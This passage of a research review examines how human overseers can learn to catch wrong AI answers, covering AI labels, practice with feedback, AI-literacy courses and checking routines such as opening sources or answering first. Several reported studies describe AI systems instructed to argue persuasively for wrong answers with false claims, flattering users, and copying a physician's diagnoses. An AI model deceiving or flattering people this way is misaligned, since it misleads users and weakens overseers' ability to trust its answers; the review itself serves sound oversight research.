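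Spearing and colleagues cite other experiments that included false items too. People rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated rather than human-written, whether or not the headlines were true, so the label produced blanket distrust.

In an experiment with 433 people in China, labelling science posts as AI-generated made people worse at telling correct posts from false ones. Participants rated the credibility of eight short posts written by GPT-4, four correct and four false. A random selection carried a red label saying the text was AI-generated. The label lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes false claims more believable, but also as cold, which makes good explanations less convincing. Alternatively,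 the label may just have made participants less sure of their judgments. The researchers had picked correct posts that people found credible and false posts that people found unconvincing, so less certainty would move both ratings towards the middle. Because the experiment used only eight posts, it would be unwise to rely on the result until someone repeats it.

These findings are consistent with the British experiment, in which an AI label changed nothing. People who open a chatbot already know it is an AI, but people who scroll past a health agency's post probably assume that a person wrote it, so the label gives them new information. Overseers, like chatbot users, already know they are dealing with an AI, so a label should neither help nor harm them.

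The nearest evidence on warnings about motives is indirect. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier work by Costello and colleagues, who had an AI talk people out of conspiracy theories. People who distrusted AI were less persuaded, so their distrust helped them keep false beliefs. But they were distrustful before the experiment began, so the finding doesn't show what a warning would have done. Researchers could test that fairly easily by giving Orchinik and Rand's paragraph to half the participants in a quiz where the AI argues for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, then comparing how well each group tells the correct arguments from the incorrect ones.

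One reason to expect little from such a test is that a warning attached to every answer can't indicate which answers are wrong. It can help only if it makes people check and the check can reveal an error. The medical trial gives a faint hint that a warning prompts checking. Students who kept their diagnosis explained their disagreement with ChatGPT somewhat more often if they had seen the notice (60% compared with 51%, p = 0.059).

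Disclosing an actual motive is more promising, because the motive bears on some answers more than others. If overseers know that a purchasing assistant has instructions to favour one supplier, they can be stricter when it recommends that supplier than when it recommends a competitor. This works only if whoever wrote the instructions discloses them honestly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A model that learned to sound convincing because human raters rewarded it has no such instructions to disclose, and its developers may not know which of its answers to warn people about.

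## Practice on labelled examples, including machine-written text

Practice on labelled examples might help people find an AI's wrong answers, which a general warning can't do. Trainees judge each item and immediately learn whether they were right, without being told what to look for.

### How people learn from examples

Psychologists call learning from labelled examples inductive learning. *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) describes how it has helped people tell apart butterfly species, bird species, X-ray findings and the work of different painters. Someone learning about butterflies sees a picture, guesses the species and then sees the right name. After enough pictures, they can often classify butterflies they have never seen.

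Learners may be unable to say what they have learned. In experiments on implicit learning, people study strings of letters such as MVXRT without knowing that a complex set of rules produced them. They then sort new strings into those that follow the rules and those that don't. They typically get about 65% right, compared with 50% for guessing. But they can't describe the rules, and some give reasons that contradict their choices.

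To teach rules, a trainer has to know in advance which signs separate lies from truths, or wrong arguments from correct ones, and lie-detection trainers often taught signs that turned out to be useless. Practice requires only a collection of correctly labelled examples. But trainees may learn any difference between the two kinds of example, including an accidental one. If the wrong answers in a collection happened to be longer, trainees would learn to distrust long answers. If they couldn't explain what they had learned, nobody would notice the mistake until they did badly at work.

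Mixing examples from different categories helps most when the categories look alike, because it draws attention to their differences. When the categories are easy to tell apart, showing one at a time helps more, because trainees can see what its members have in common. Immediate feedback stops trainees from memorizing their own mistakes. The final test has to use new examples, because trainees could remember the old ones.

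Feedback alone helped only slightly in the lie-detection courses that Hauch and colleagues reviewed, perhaps because liars and truth-tellers differ so little.

### Recognizing machine-written text

Machine-written text suits this kind of training because researchers know which texts they generated, so the labels are certain. In an early study described in *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), Clark and colleagues found that untrained people often couldn't tell the output of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, from human writing. Ippolito and colleagues found that software most easily detected the machine-written text that fooled people.

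*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports an experiment at Charles University in Prague that tested whether practice helps people recognize AI-generated text. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback either after every judgement or only at the end. Those who received immediate feedback became significantly more accurate. Both groups judged texts, so exposure alone doesn't explain the improvement.

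The feedback also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. According to the researchers, people start with mistaken ideas about the style and readability of AI writing, and feedback helps correct these ideas. Better-matched confidence is useful even to someone who remains a mediocre judge. For example, a teacher who knows she is guessing about an essay is less likely to accuse its author of cheating.

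People who often use language models for writing seem to have had this practice already. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired annotators to read 300 non-fiction articles, decide whether a person or an AI had written each one, and explain the decision in a paragraph. Annotators with this experience did extremely well without any training or feedback. The majority verdict of five such annotators was wrong for only one article. It did better than most of the detection software the researchers tried, even when the AI's text had been paraphrased or "humanized" to avoid detection.

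A panel of five is more accurate than its members, however. If their errors were unrelated, each expert could have been wrong about one article in 14 and the majority would still have been right about roughly 299 out of 300. Russell and colleagues also didn't assign people to use ChatGPT often, so the experts may have differed from other annotators in other ways, such as an interest in writing. Still, practice is a plausible explanation. A person who has a chatbot draft emails every day reads a lot of text that they know a machine wrote, and can compare it with what their colleagues write.

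The experts relied heavily on particular words, and they also noticed subtler features that are hard for software to assess. Much of their knowledge was therefore explicit, unlike that of the people who sorted letter strings. But the articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which newer models have since surpassed, so the results can't show whether the same words still identify text from a model released in 2026.

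Loth and colleagues provide some evidence that these cues differ between models. On their website, JudgeGPT, visitors read fragments of news and use separate sliders to rate whether a person or a machine wrote each one and whether it seems genuine. On a scale where lower scores mean "more human", visitors gave GPT-4's fragments an average of 0.20 and gave those from the newer GPT-4o 0.47. Newer models are evidently not always harder to recognize, and someone who has learned one model's cues may do badly with another's. These averages are based on little data, though, since 154 people supplied only 918 ratings for all the models and human writers together.

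Overall, JudgeGPT's visitors did not rate machine-written fragments as significantly more machine-like than human-written ones. Loth and colleagues nevertheless report a learning effect, because the average score fell early in people's sessions. A lower score means only that visitors became more inclined to think a person had written the text. They would have become more accurate if the score had fallen mainly for human-written fragments, but the overall average combines both kinds. Visitors also made about six ratings each, which leaves little time to learn.

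People who said they were more familiar with fake news were somewhat better at identifying the source (a correlation of 0.35). Loth and colleagues suggest that such experience may work as training, though they describe their causal claims as hypotheses that need randomized experiments. It is just as possible that people who are good at identifying the source take more interest in fake news.

Overseers already know that an AI wrote the answer, so learning to detect machine-written text would not help them. The training method could, but its success with machine-written text does not guarantee that it will work for wrong answers. Words that a model uses often can appear in both its correct and its wrong answers, so trainees who practise on a single model's answers have to find some other difference between the right and wrong ones, and there may be much less to find.

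### Practice on true and false headlines

Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues tested practice on a task closer to the overseer's. They randomly assigned 282 US residents to four groups. One group received no training, one played the inoculation game Bad News, and the other two practised on 42 headlines, half of them true. The two practice groups answered "true" or "false" to each headline and then learned whether they were right. One of these groups used a version with brighter colours, a progress bar, badges and a chatty narrator. Everyone then rated 36 new headlines from 1 ("certainly false") to 7 ("certainly true").

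Neither version of the training detectably improved people's judgement. The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 for the untrained, plain practice and Bad News groups, and 0.81 for the group with the badges and narrator. The data were about 38 times more likely if the groups didn't differ than if they did. But with about 70 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.04, the gain Guo and colleagues later found for their full briefing.

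Trainees didn't improve during the practice either. The share of true headlines they called true exceeded the share of false headlines they called true by 60 percentage points in the first 14 headlines, but by only 51 in the last 14. Everyone saw the three sets of headlines in the same order, so the last set may have been harder.

The researchers suggest the practice was too short. Trainees saw 21 headlines of each kind once, whereas participants in a successful experiment with shapes saw 32 examples of each category twice. Untrained people were also fairly good at the task already. If true and false headlines are easier to tell apart than the researchers expected, showing one kind at a time might have worked better than mixing them.

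A headline-by-headline comparison of ratings showed a hint of learning. People who did either version of the practice rated false headlines about 0.15 points lower than the untrained group did, and rated slightly more than half of the true ones higher. These differences were small and only marginally distinguishable from the results for Bad News. More practice might enlarge them, but the experiment can't show that it would.

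Another possible reason is that the practice headlines included their sources and the test headlines didn't. The true practice headlines came from outlets such as the BBC and NPR, so trainees may have learned to look at the source. The researchers removed the sources from the test to see whether people could judge the headlines without them.

A more basic difficulty is that false headlines may have little in common, unlike butterflies of one species, which share a wing pattern. Any factual error can make a headline false. The researchers mention a false claim that a politician's son had been arrested for murder and a true one that Donald Trump had donated $1 million to hurricane recovery in Texas. Knowing whether one is true hardly helps a reader judge the other. The same applies to an AI's answers, unless a particular system tends to repeat the same kind of mistake.

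The game features didn't make the training more appealing either. Of the trainees who did the plain practice, 69% said they would do it again in their own time, compared with 56% of those who played Bad News and 43% of those who practised with badges and a narrator. An employer who wants staff to practise could probably leave out the badges.

### Feedback after an inoculation game

Practice helped when researchers added it to inoculation games. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tested this in six experiments, reported in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. Three of the researchers had worked on earlier studies of these games, and the team was partly responding to the criticism that the game Bad News makes people distrust true news as well as false.

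In the first experiment, 191 people rated 12 posts, played the game Bad News and then rated 12 different posts. Half of them received feedback on whether each of the later posts was real and which manipulation technique, if any, it used. A week later, everyone rated the first 12 posts again. Those who received feedback lowered their ratings of false posts by 0.56 standard deviations more than those who only played the game. Leder and colleagues also report that the feedback group gave the true posts higher ratings.

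The feedback group may partly have learned to give more extreme ratings. The program praised them only for rating a false post 1 or 2, or a true post 6 or 7. Higham and colleagues showed that more extreme ratings can widen the gap between the average ratings of true and false posts even when people are no better at telling them apart.

The second experiment, with just over 300 people in Britain, therefore compared three kinds of feedback. One group learned only whether each rating was on the correct side of the middle. Another also had to name the manipulation technique, and a third saw the ideal rating, which was always 1 or 7. A week later, ratings of false posts had dropped 0.35 standard deviations more in the first group than among people who had only played the game. In the group that saw the ideal ratings, they had dropped 0.71 more, and almost half of that group gave false posts the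 lowest rating. Leder and colleagues see little practical value in this, since real misinformation is rarely so clear-cut.

Naming the technique didn't seem to help. That group's extra drop for false posts was 0.21 standard deviations, which could be chance, and was smaller than the drop among people who learned only whether they were right. All three groups rated true posts as more reliable than the game-only group did, but this result is less certain than the one for false posts because the test included only three true posts.

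The other four experiments took place in the public versions of Bad News and Harmony Square, a similar game in which players disrupt a peaceful community during an election. At the end of the game, players judged four or five headlines and received feedback. Harmony Square players who called a real headline misleading read a warning against too much scepticism.

Without this exercise, both games lowered players' ratings of true news items as well as false ones. With it, players became better at telling the two apart, mainly because they judged the true items more accurately. Leder and colleagues report confirming the improvement with signal detection theory. The exercise seems to have undone the distrust that the games created, which would explain why the gain came mainly from true items.

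These last four experiments are weaker evidence than the first two because the researchers did not assign players at random. They switched the exercise on and off at different times, so the two sets of players may have differed. In two of the experiments, they collected data only with the exercise on.

In all six experiments, everyone who received the feedback also played a game, so the results can't show what practice would achieve alone. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues tested practice alone, with more examples, and found no improvement. The material may explain the difference. In Leder's first two experiments, the false posts in both the exercise and the test used the six techniques from Bad News. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues deliberately chose headlines from the internet without regard to any technique. Lie-detection training in the 2005 experiments also helped only when its cues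 came from the test material.

One of Leder's later experiments counts against this explanation. Players who did the exercise improved on a standard set of four true and four false headlines that was not designed around the game. An earlier study without the exercise had found no improvement on these headlines. But these were separate studies, so the comparison would be worth repeating with players randomly assigned to play with or without the exercise.

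### An adviser that was always wrong

Jones and colleagues found that people learned to stop following an unreliable AI adviser only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. This feedback may have taught them how often the adviser was right rather than how to recognize its wrong arguments.

In these experiments, people first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make false claims. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the AI was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, the AI always argued for the wrong answer to a question chosen because the student had answered it correctly and with high confidence (95% on average).

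Some of the students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and the hint stated an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
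| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback made students warier of an unreliable source of hints. The hints contained no arguments, so the students can only have learned how often the source was right. On the researchers' main measure, the effect of the AI's track record was not significantly larger in conversations than with hints. The students who talked to the AI may therefore also have learned only how often it was right.

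In signal detection theory, learning how often an adviser is right helps a person choose a threshold for accepting its answers. Learning to recognize its wrong arguments would improve their discrimination, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the adviser is always wrong, knowing its accuracy is enough, because the person can ignore its answers. But knowing that an AI is usually right can't help anyone find the three wrong answers among 30.

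Feedback can even make people more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer. Among students whose AI had been right four times, 67% of those given feedback gave up their correct answer to the fifth question, compared with 38% of those given none. The students had learned from the feedback that the AI was reliable, so they trusted it when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned to test this comparison, but with about 50 students in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. An overseer who gets regular feedback on a good AI system could become careless in the same way.

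The first experiment measures discrimination more directly. Its 123 students received feedback after every conversation, and in the fifth the AI argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong answer with others. Students accepted the right answer 76% of the time and the wrong one 82% of the time, a d′ of about −0.2, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Students were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards. The questions were the ones each student had been least sure about, and an overseer most needs to judge the argument itself when unsure of the answer.

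The experiment doesn't show that longer practice would fail, because it gave people only four conversations, on unrelated subjects. The AI also argued differently for right and wrong answers, in ways people might have learned to recognize. It used mathematics and general scientific principles more often when arguing for the right answer. When arguing for the wrong one, it more often began by acknowledging the other person's view, with phrases such as "I get why you'd think that". It also made false statements in 94% of those conversations, compared with 7% when arguing for the right answer, but people need to know or check the facts to notice them.

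Such habits can change from one model to the next. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the fourth used GPT-5. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. But when it argued for a wrong answer, it made misleading statements more often than GPT-4.5 did (84% compared with 66%). Trainees who had practised on the older model might have learned to watch for habits that were much less common in the newer one.

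Even without feedback, people sometimes noticed that the AI was wrong, but this didn't change how they treated it later. In the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with students who received no feedback in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet students who had seen only wrong arguments were about as easy to persuade in the fifth conversation as those who had seen only right ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable. If so, feedback would help partly by confirming suspicions that people already have.

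### Choosing examples for overseers

A practice course for overseers would need AI answers already known to be right or wrong. These could be answers about old cases with known outcomes, such as scans where a biopsy later confirmed the diagnosis, or programs that experts have tested thoroughly. The right and wrong answers should come from the same model and the same kind of task. Otherwise trainees might learn to tell two models apart, or easy tasks from hard ones.

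The trainer also has to decide how many of the examples should be wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a realistic set of 40 answers contains only four mistakes, which is very little to learn from. A set with 20 mistakes gives trainees more to study, but leads them to think the AI is wrong half the time. Jones's students formed that kind of impression after four conversations. Trainees who expected that many mistakes at work would reject too many correct answers.

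Trainees could practise first on an equal mix of correct and wrong answers and then on a realistic mix, with feedback on both. The first set would let them learn what wrong answers look like, and the second would help them adjust how readily they accept answers. The feedback should point out correct answers they rejected as clearly as wrong ones they accepted, as the exercise in Harmony Square did for real headlines. To find out whether either set had made them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, the trainer would have to compare trainees with untrained overseers on new answers.

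## AI-literacy courses and checking routines

Most employers don't have a set of AI answers with known mistakes for their staff to practise on. An AI-literacy course is easier to arrange because it teaches how language models work and where they go wrong without needing examples from the employer's own system. Employers can also teach a checking routine, such as opening the sources an AI cites. Researchers have studied both, but many of the experiments on checking changed what people saw on the screen instead of training them to check.

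### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts (the instructions a user types) and how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

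Assessors graded each physician's diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which version the physician had seen. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

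People can evidently take a long course on AI and still do much worse when an AI gives them wrong advice. The trial doesn't show what effect the course had, because every physician in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost more, which would mean the course helped.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. The physicians might have done as badly if the same errors had appeared in a colleague's notes. If so, the trial found a general weakness in how people use advice, and lessons about language models might do little to fix it. The objection concerns the cause of the problem more than its size, and an employer would still have to deal with the wrong diagnoses.

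The size of the effect is also uncertain, because physicians who received a wrong recommendation also missed out on a right one. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, randomly gave some AI-trained physicians access to a language model and the others only conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If good advice adds 27.5 points per case, going without it on half the cases would lower a physician's average by almost 14 points, even if the wrong advice misled nobody.

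The two trials provided AI help in different forms, so the match may be a coincidence. Measuring how much of the drop came from false acceptance would require a third group that received no recommendation on the three altered cases.

The companion trial had no untrained group either. Its physicians scored 11.5 points lower with the language model than the model did on its own. They either rejected some of its good advice or, despite their training in prompting, got worse answers from it than the researchers did.

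### Trained and untrained students

Two studies of school students did include an untrained group. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), some high-school seniors read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They followed the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text didn't reduce this. According to a summary on the University of Warwick's website, the text may also have led students to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

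A longer, more practical course had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils learned why language models give incomplete or incorrect answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

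The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, and the untrained pupils accepted 66.7%. The trained pupils also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% compared with 79.2%), but that difference could easily be chance. Clerc and colleagues calculated d′, a measure of how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, as 0.53 for trained pupils and 0.28 for untrained pupils. This difference could also be chance, so it is unclear whether the workshop improved that ability.

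The workshop had a clearer effect on what pupils did next. After accepting a poor prompt, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had. The same lesson might have helped the students in Jones and colleagues' study, who sometimes noticed that an AI was wrong but trusted it just as much afterwards.

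The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The main test was also about prompts, and a pupil can spot missing information in a prompt by comparing it with the problem on paper. Finding a false statement in a fluent answer is harder, and the workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources.

Courses like these describe how language models in general fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) instead taught people which kinds of question a particular model often gets wrong. For example, such a lesson might tell overseers that the model is unreliable on tax law but good on contracts. People who learned these patterns became better at anticipating when the model was likely to be wrong, but their accuracy when working with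 the model did not improve.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on whether people notice false AI output, separates three steps that studies often combine: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. Lessons on failure patterns help with the first step, but a person who knows that an answer is risky may still have no way to find the right one. In one set of experiments cited in the review, by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail also led people to catch more errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. Such descriptions could help people tell right answers from wrong ones because, unlike a one-line warning, they point to particular answers.

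Questionnaires about AI literacy would be a poor way to judge any of these courses. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated theirs (55.2 compared with 51.4). But in Clerc's study, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes had no reliable link with how they used the chatbot. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes research in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated more. A course that makes people feel competent could therefore make them less inclined to check.

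### Deciding when to ask, and learning from being fooled

Some courses teach people to be selective about what they ask an AI. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested this in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another looked at images on the same subject, and a control group saw neither. All participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT for help in various situations.

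For higher-risk situations, the average intention was 3.12 out of 5 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Intentions for lower-risk situations didn't change. This looks more sensible than blanket distrust, because people became more cautious only where a wrong answer could do more harm.

But people stated these intentions before ChatGPT had answered anything, so the trial can't show whether they would recognize a wrong answer. Some of the risky questions they decided not to ask might have received correct and useful replies. Overseers rarely choose whether to get an AI's answer, but the same lesson could help them decide which answers to check thoroughly.

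*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes a more ambitious course with eight learning outcomes. The main one is deciding whether to accept an AI output, verify it, or pass it to a human expert. Learners practise by rating the risk of tasks with traffic-light colours, such as green for a birthday poem and red for a clause in a legal contract.

Komissarov argues that people must experience AI failures to learn from them. Learners start out impressed, then get caught by a failure such as an invented citation, and then work out when to trust the AI and when to check. Merely telling students that AI makes things up, he says, is like giving them the supportive statements that worked less well in McGuire's experiments. Puppart and Aru's result fits this view, since their students only read about ChatGPT's faults.

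The comparison with McGuire is loose, as Komissarov partly acknowledges, because people learning about AI need a new skill and have no existing belief to protect. He calls the idea empirically untested for AI and supports it only with informal observations from his own teaching. Being fooled could also make people warier of every answer, as happened to many players of Bad News. Komissarov reports that his students ended up trusting AI in some areas and checking it in others, but testing them on both correct and wrong answers would provide much better evidence.

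### Opening sources and looking for contradictions

A checking routine could have overseers check each answer's cited sources and look for contradictions in its argument. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied both sources and contradictions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They showed 308 American adults answers from a fictional AI called Theta to eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

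The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's. The last column gives the d′ that follows from the two rates.

| What came with Theta's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

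Two of the d′ values are negative, probably because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, and Theta's wrong answers tended to agree with people's own guesses.

Explanations made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more willing to accept correct answers and less willing to accept wrong ones. When people had both, the explanation cancelled most of the sources' protection against wrong answers.

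These are effects of the display, since nobody taught the participants to use the links. Most of them (189 of 308) never opened a source. When people did open one, they accepted 63.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. They also accepted more of the correct answers (81.7% compared with 74.8%). The corresponding d′ is about 0.57 with a source open and almost zero without.

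People chose whether to open the links, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike some that AIs cite. Even so, people who opened a source accepted most of the wrong answers. Opening a page evidently isn't enough unless the reader finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim.

Contradictions were easier to use because people could spot them without leaving the page. One of Theta's answers contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. No explanation for a correct answer contradicted itself, so people in this experiment could have rejected every self-contradictory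 answer without rejecting a correct one.

But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so someone who looked only for contradictions would have missed the other nine. The explanations were also under 180 words and needed no special knowledge. Kim and colleagues warn that people may not notice contradictions in longer or more technical answers. The researchers hadn't planned which answers would contain contradictions, so those three may have been less convincing for other reasons.

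An earlier, smaller part of the study came closer to teaching a routine. Sixteen people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, then tried the same questions again after seeing examples of follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 second attempts. The examples led more people to ask for sources, and checking sources seemed to help. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked a source in seven of those cases.

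### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Overseers can also form their own answer before they look at the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study led by Orson Xu in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with the help of an AI. People deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first. Even physicians did this, and the AI's written explanations influenced physicians particularly strongly when the explanations came first.

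Physicians' accuracy otherwise held steady, even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis. For members of the public, explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence.

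The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which expertise gave less protection. Radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When later suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestions were right. For the least experienced, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%. A short course is unlikely to protect people better than years of practice did, so a routine that hides the AI's answer at first has some appeal.

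However, less deference is useful only when the AI is wrong. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether physicians did better seeing the AI's analysis before or after giving their own answer, using an AI that was usually right. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a custom version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

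Physicians who answered first could revise their diagnosis and next steps after seeing the AI's analysis. Their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the analysis usually helped, but some physicians gave up better answers after seeing it. Everett's trial can't show whether answering first protects people when an AI is often wrong, and Xu's can't show how much good advice people would reject if they deferred less. Together, the trials suggest that answering first mostly shifts response bias.

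Both studies fixed the order in which people worked, so neither tested whether overseers would stick to the routine on their own. In Everett's trial, six of the 43 physicians told to answer first didn't always follow the instructions. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looked at what people do without such instructions. Users who accepted few wrong answers tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the AI's response, while those who accepted many kept going back to the response. These are only correlations, and people who are good at a task may find it easier to work independently.

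The routine can also give overseers false reassurance if they show the AI their answer, because the AI may copy it. In Everett's trial, the AI received the physician's answer before giving its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of cases, it repeated all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether training users can make an AI less likely to copy their mistakes. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness in a survival situation, first alone and then with an AI, and did so again after training in how to write prompts. The AI copied fewer of their wrong rankings after the training, but their mistakes still carried over into its advice. A simpler precaution is for users to write down their own answer and not show it to the AI until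 the AI has answered.

Many overseers can't answer the question themselves. Before reading the AI's argument, they could still decide what evidence would settle the question, such as a particular paragraph or test result, and look for it. Neither trial tested that version.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

After finding that AI-trained physicians did worse with flawed advice, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried changing how the advice was presented. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, again all AI-trained. They diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each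 rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had taken the training, so the improvement came from the display.

That figure is an average over all six cases, three with correct advice and three with wrong advice. If the display made no difference when ChatGPT was right, it must have added about 15 points when ChatGPT was wrong. If it lowered scores by 5 points on the cases with correct advice, it must have added about 20 on the others. The average fits both possibilities, so it doesn't show whether the display caused any false rejections.

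Because the lights differ from answer to answer, accurate ones would let physicians be stricter with the answers that are more likely to be wrong. But the physicians may simply be following the verdict of three other AI systems, and their own ability to judge an argument may not have improved. They would not have this help when using a tool without the lights.

### What a minute of checking buys

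Opening sources is the only one of these routines that was associated with both fewer false acceptances and fewer false rejections. But people in Kim's experiment spent longer on a question when they opened a source (2.11 minutes) than when they had links but ignored them (1.08 minutes).

Suppose an AI answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and opening a source would help everyone as much as it helped the people who chose to open one. Overseers who always opened a source would wrongly accept about 13 fewer answers and wrongly reject about 62 fewer. They would spend about 17 extra hours, or roughly 14 minutes for each mistake avoided. That is worth the time for medical diagnoses, but probably not for restaurant recommendations. Kim's questions were unusually hard, so the benefit might be smaller in ordinary work.

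Answering first seems to add a similar amount of time per case, though a smaller share of the total. Physicians in Everett's trial took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded the six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was no longer easy to explain by chance. The AI was usually right, and answering first did not measurably improve the physicians' accuracy.

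A course takes time only once. Clerc's workshop took two hours, about as long as opening sources for 120 of Kim's questions. If the workshop caused the difference between the two groups of pupils, it stopped pupils from accepting about three poor prompts for every good one when the two kinds were equally common. With nine good prompts for every poor one, the extra rejections would have included more good prompts than poor ones, although the effect on good prompts is too uncertain to rely on.

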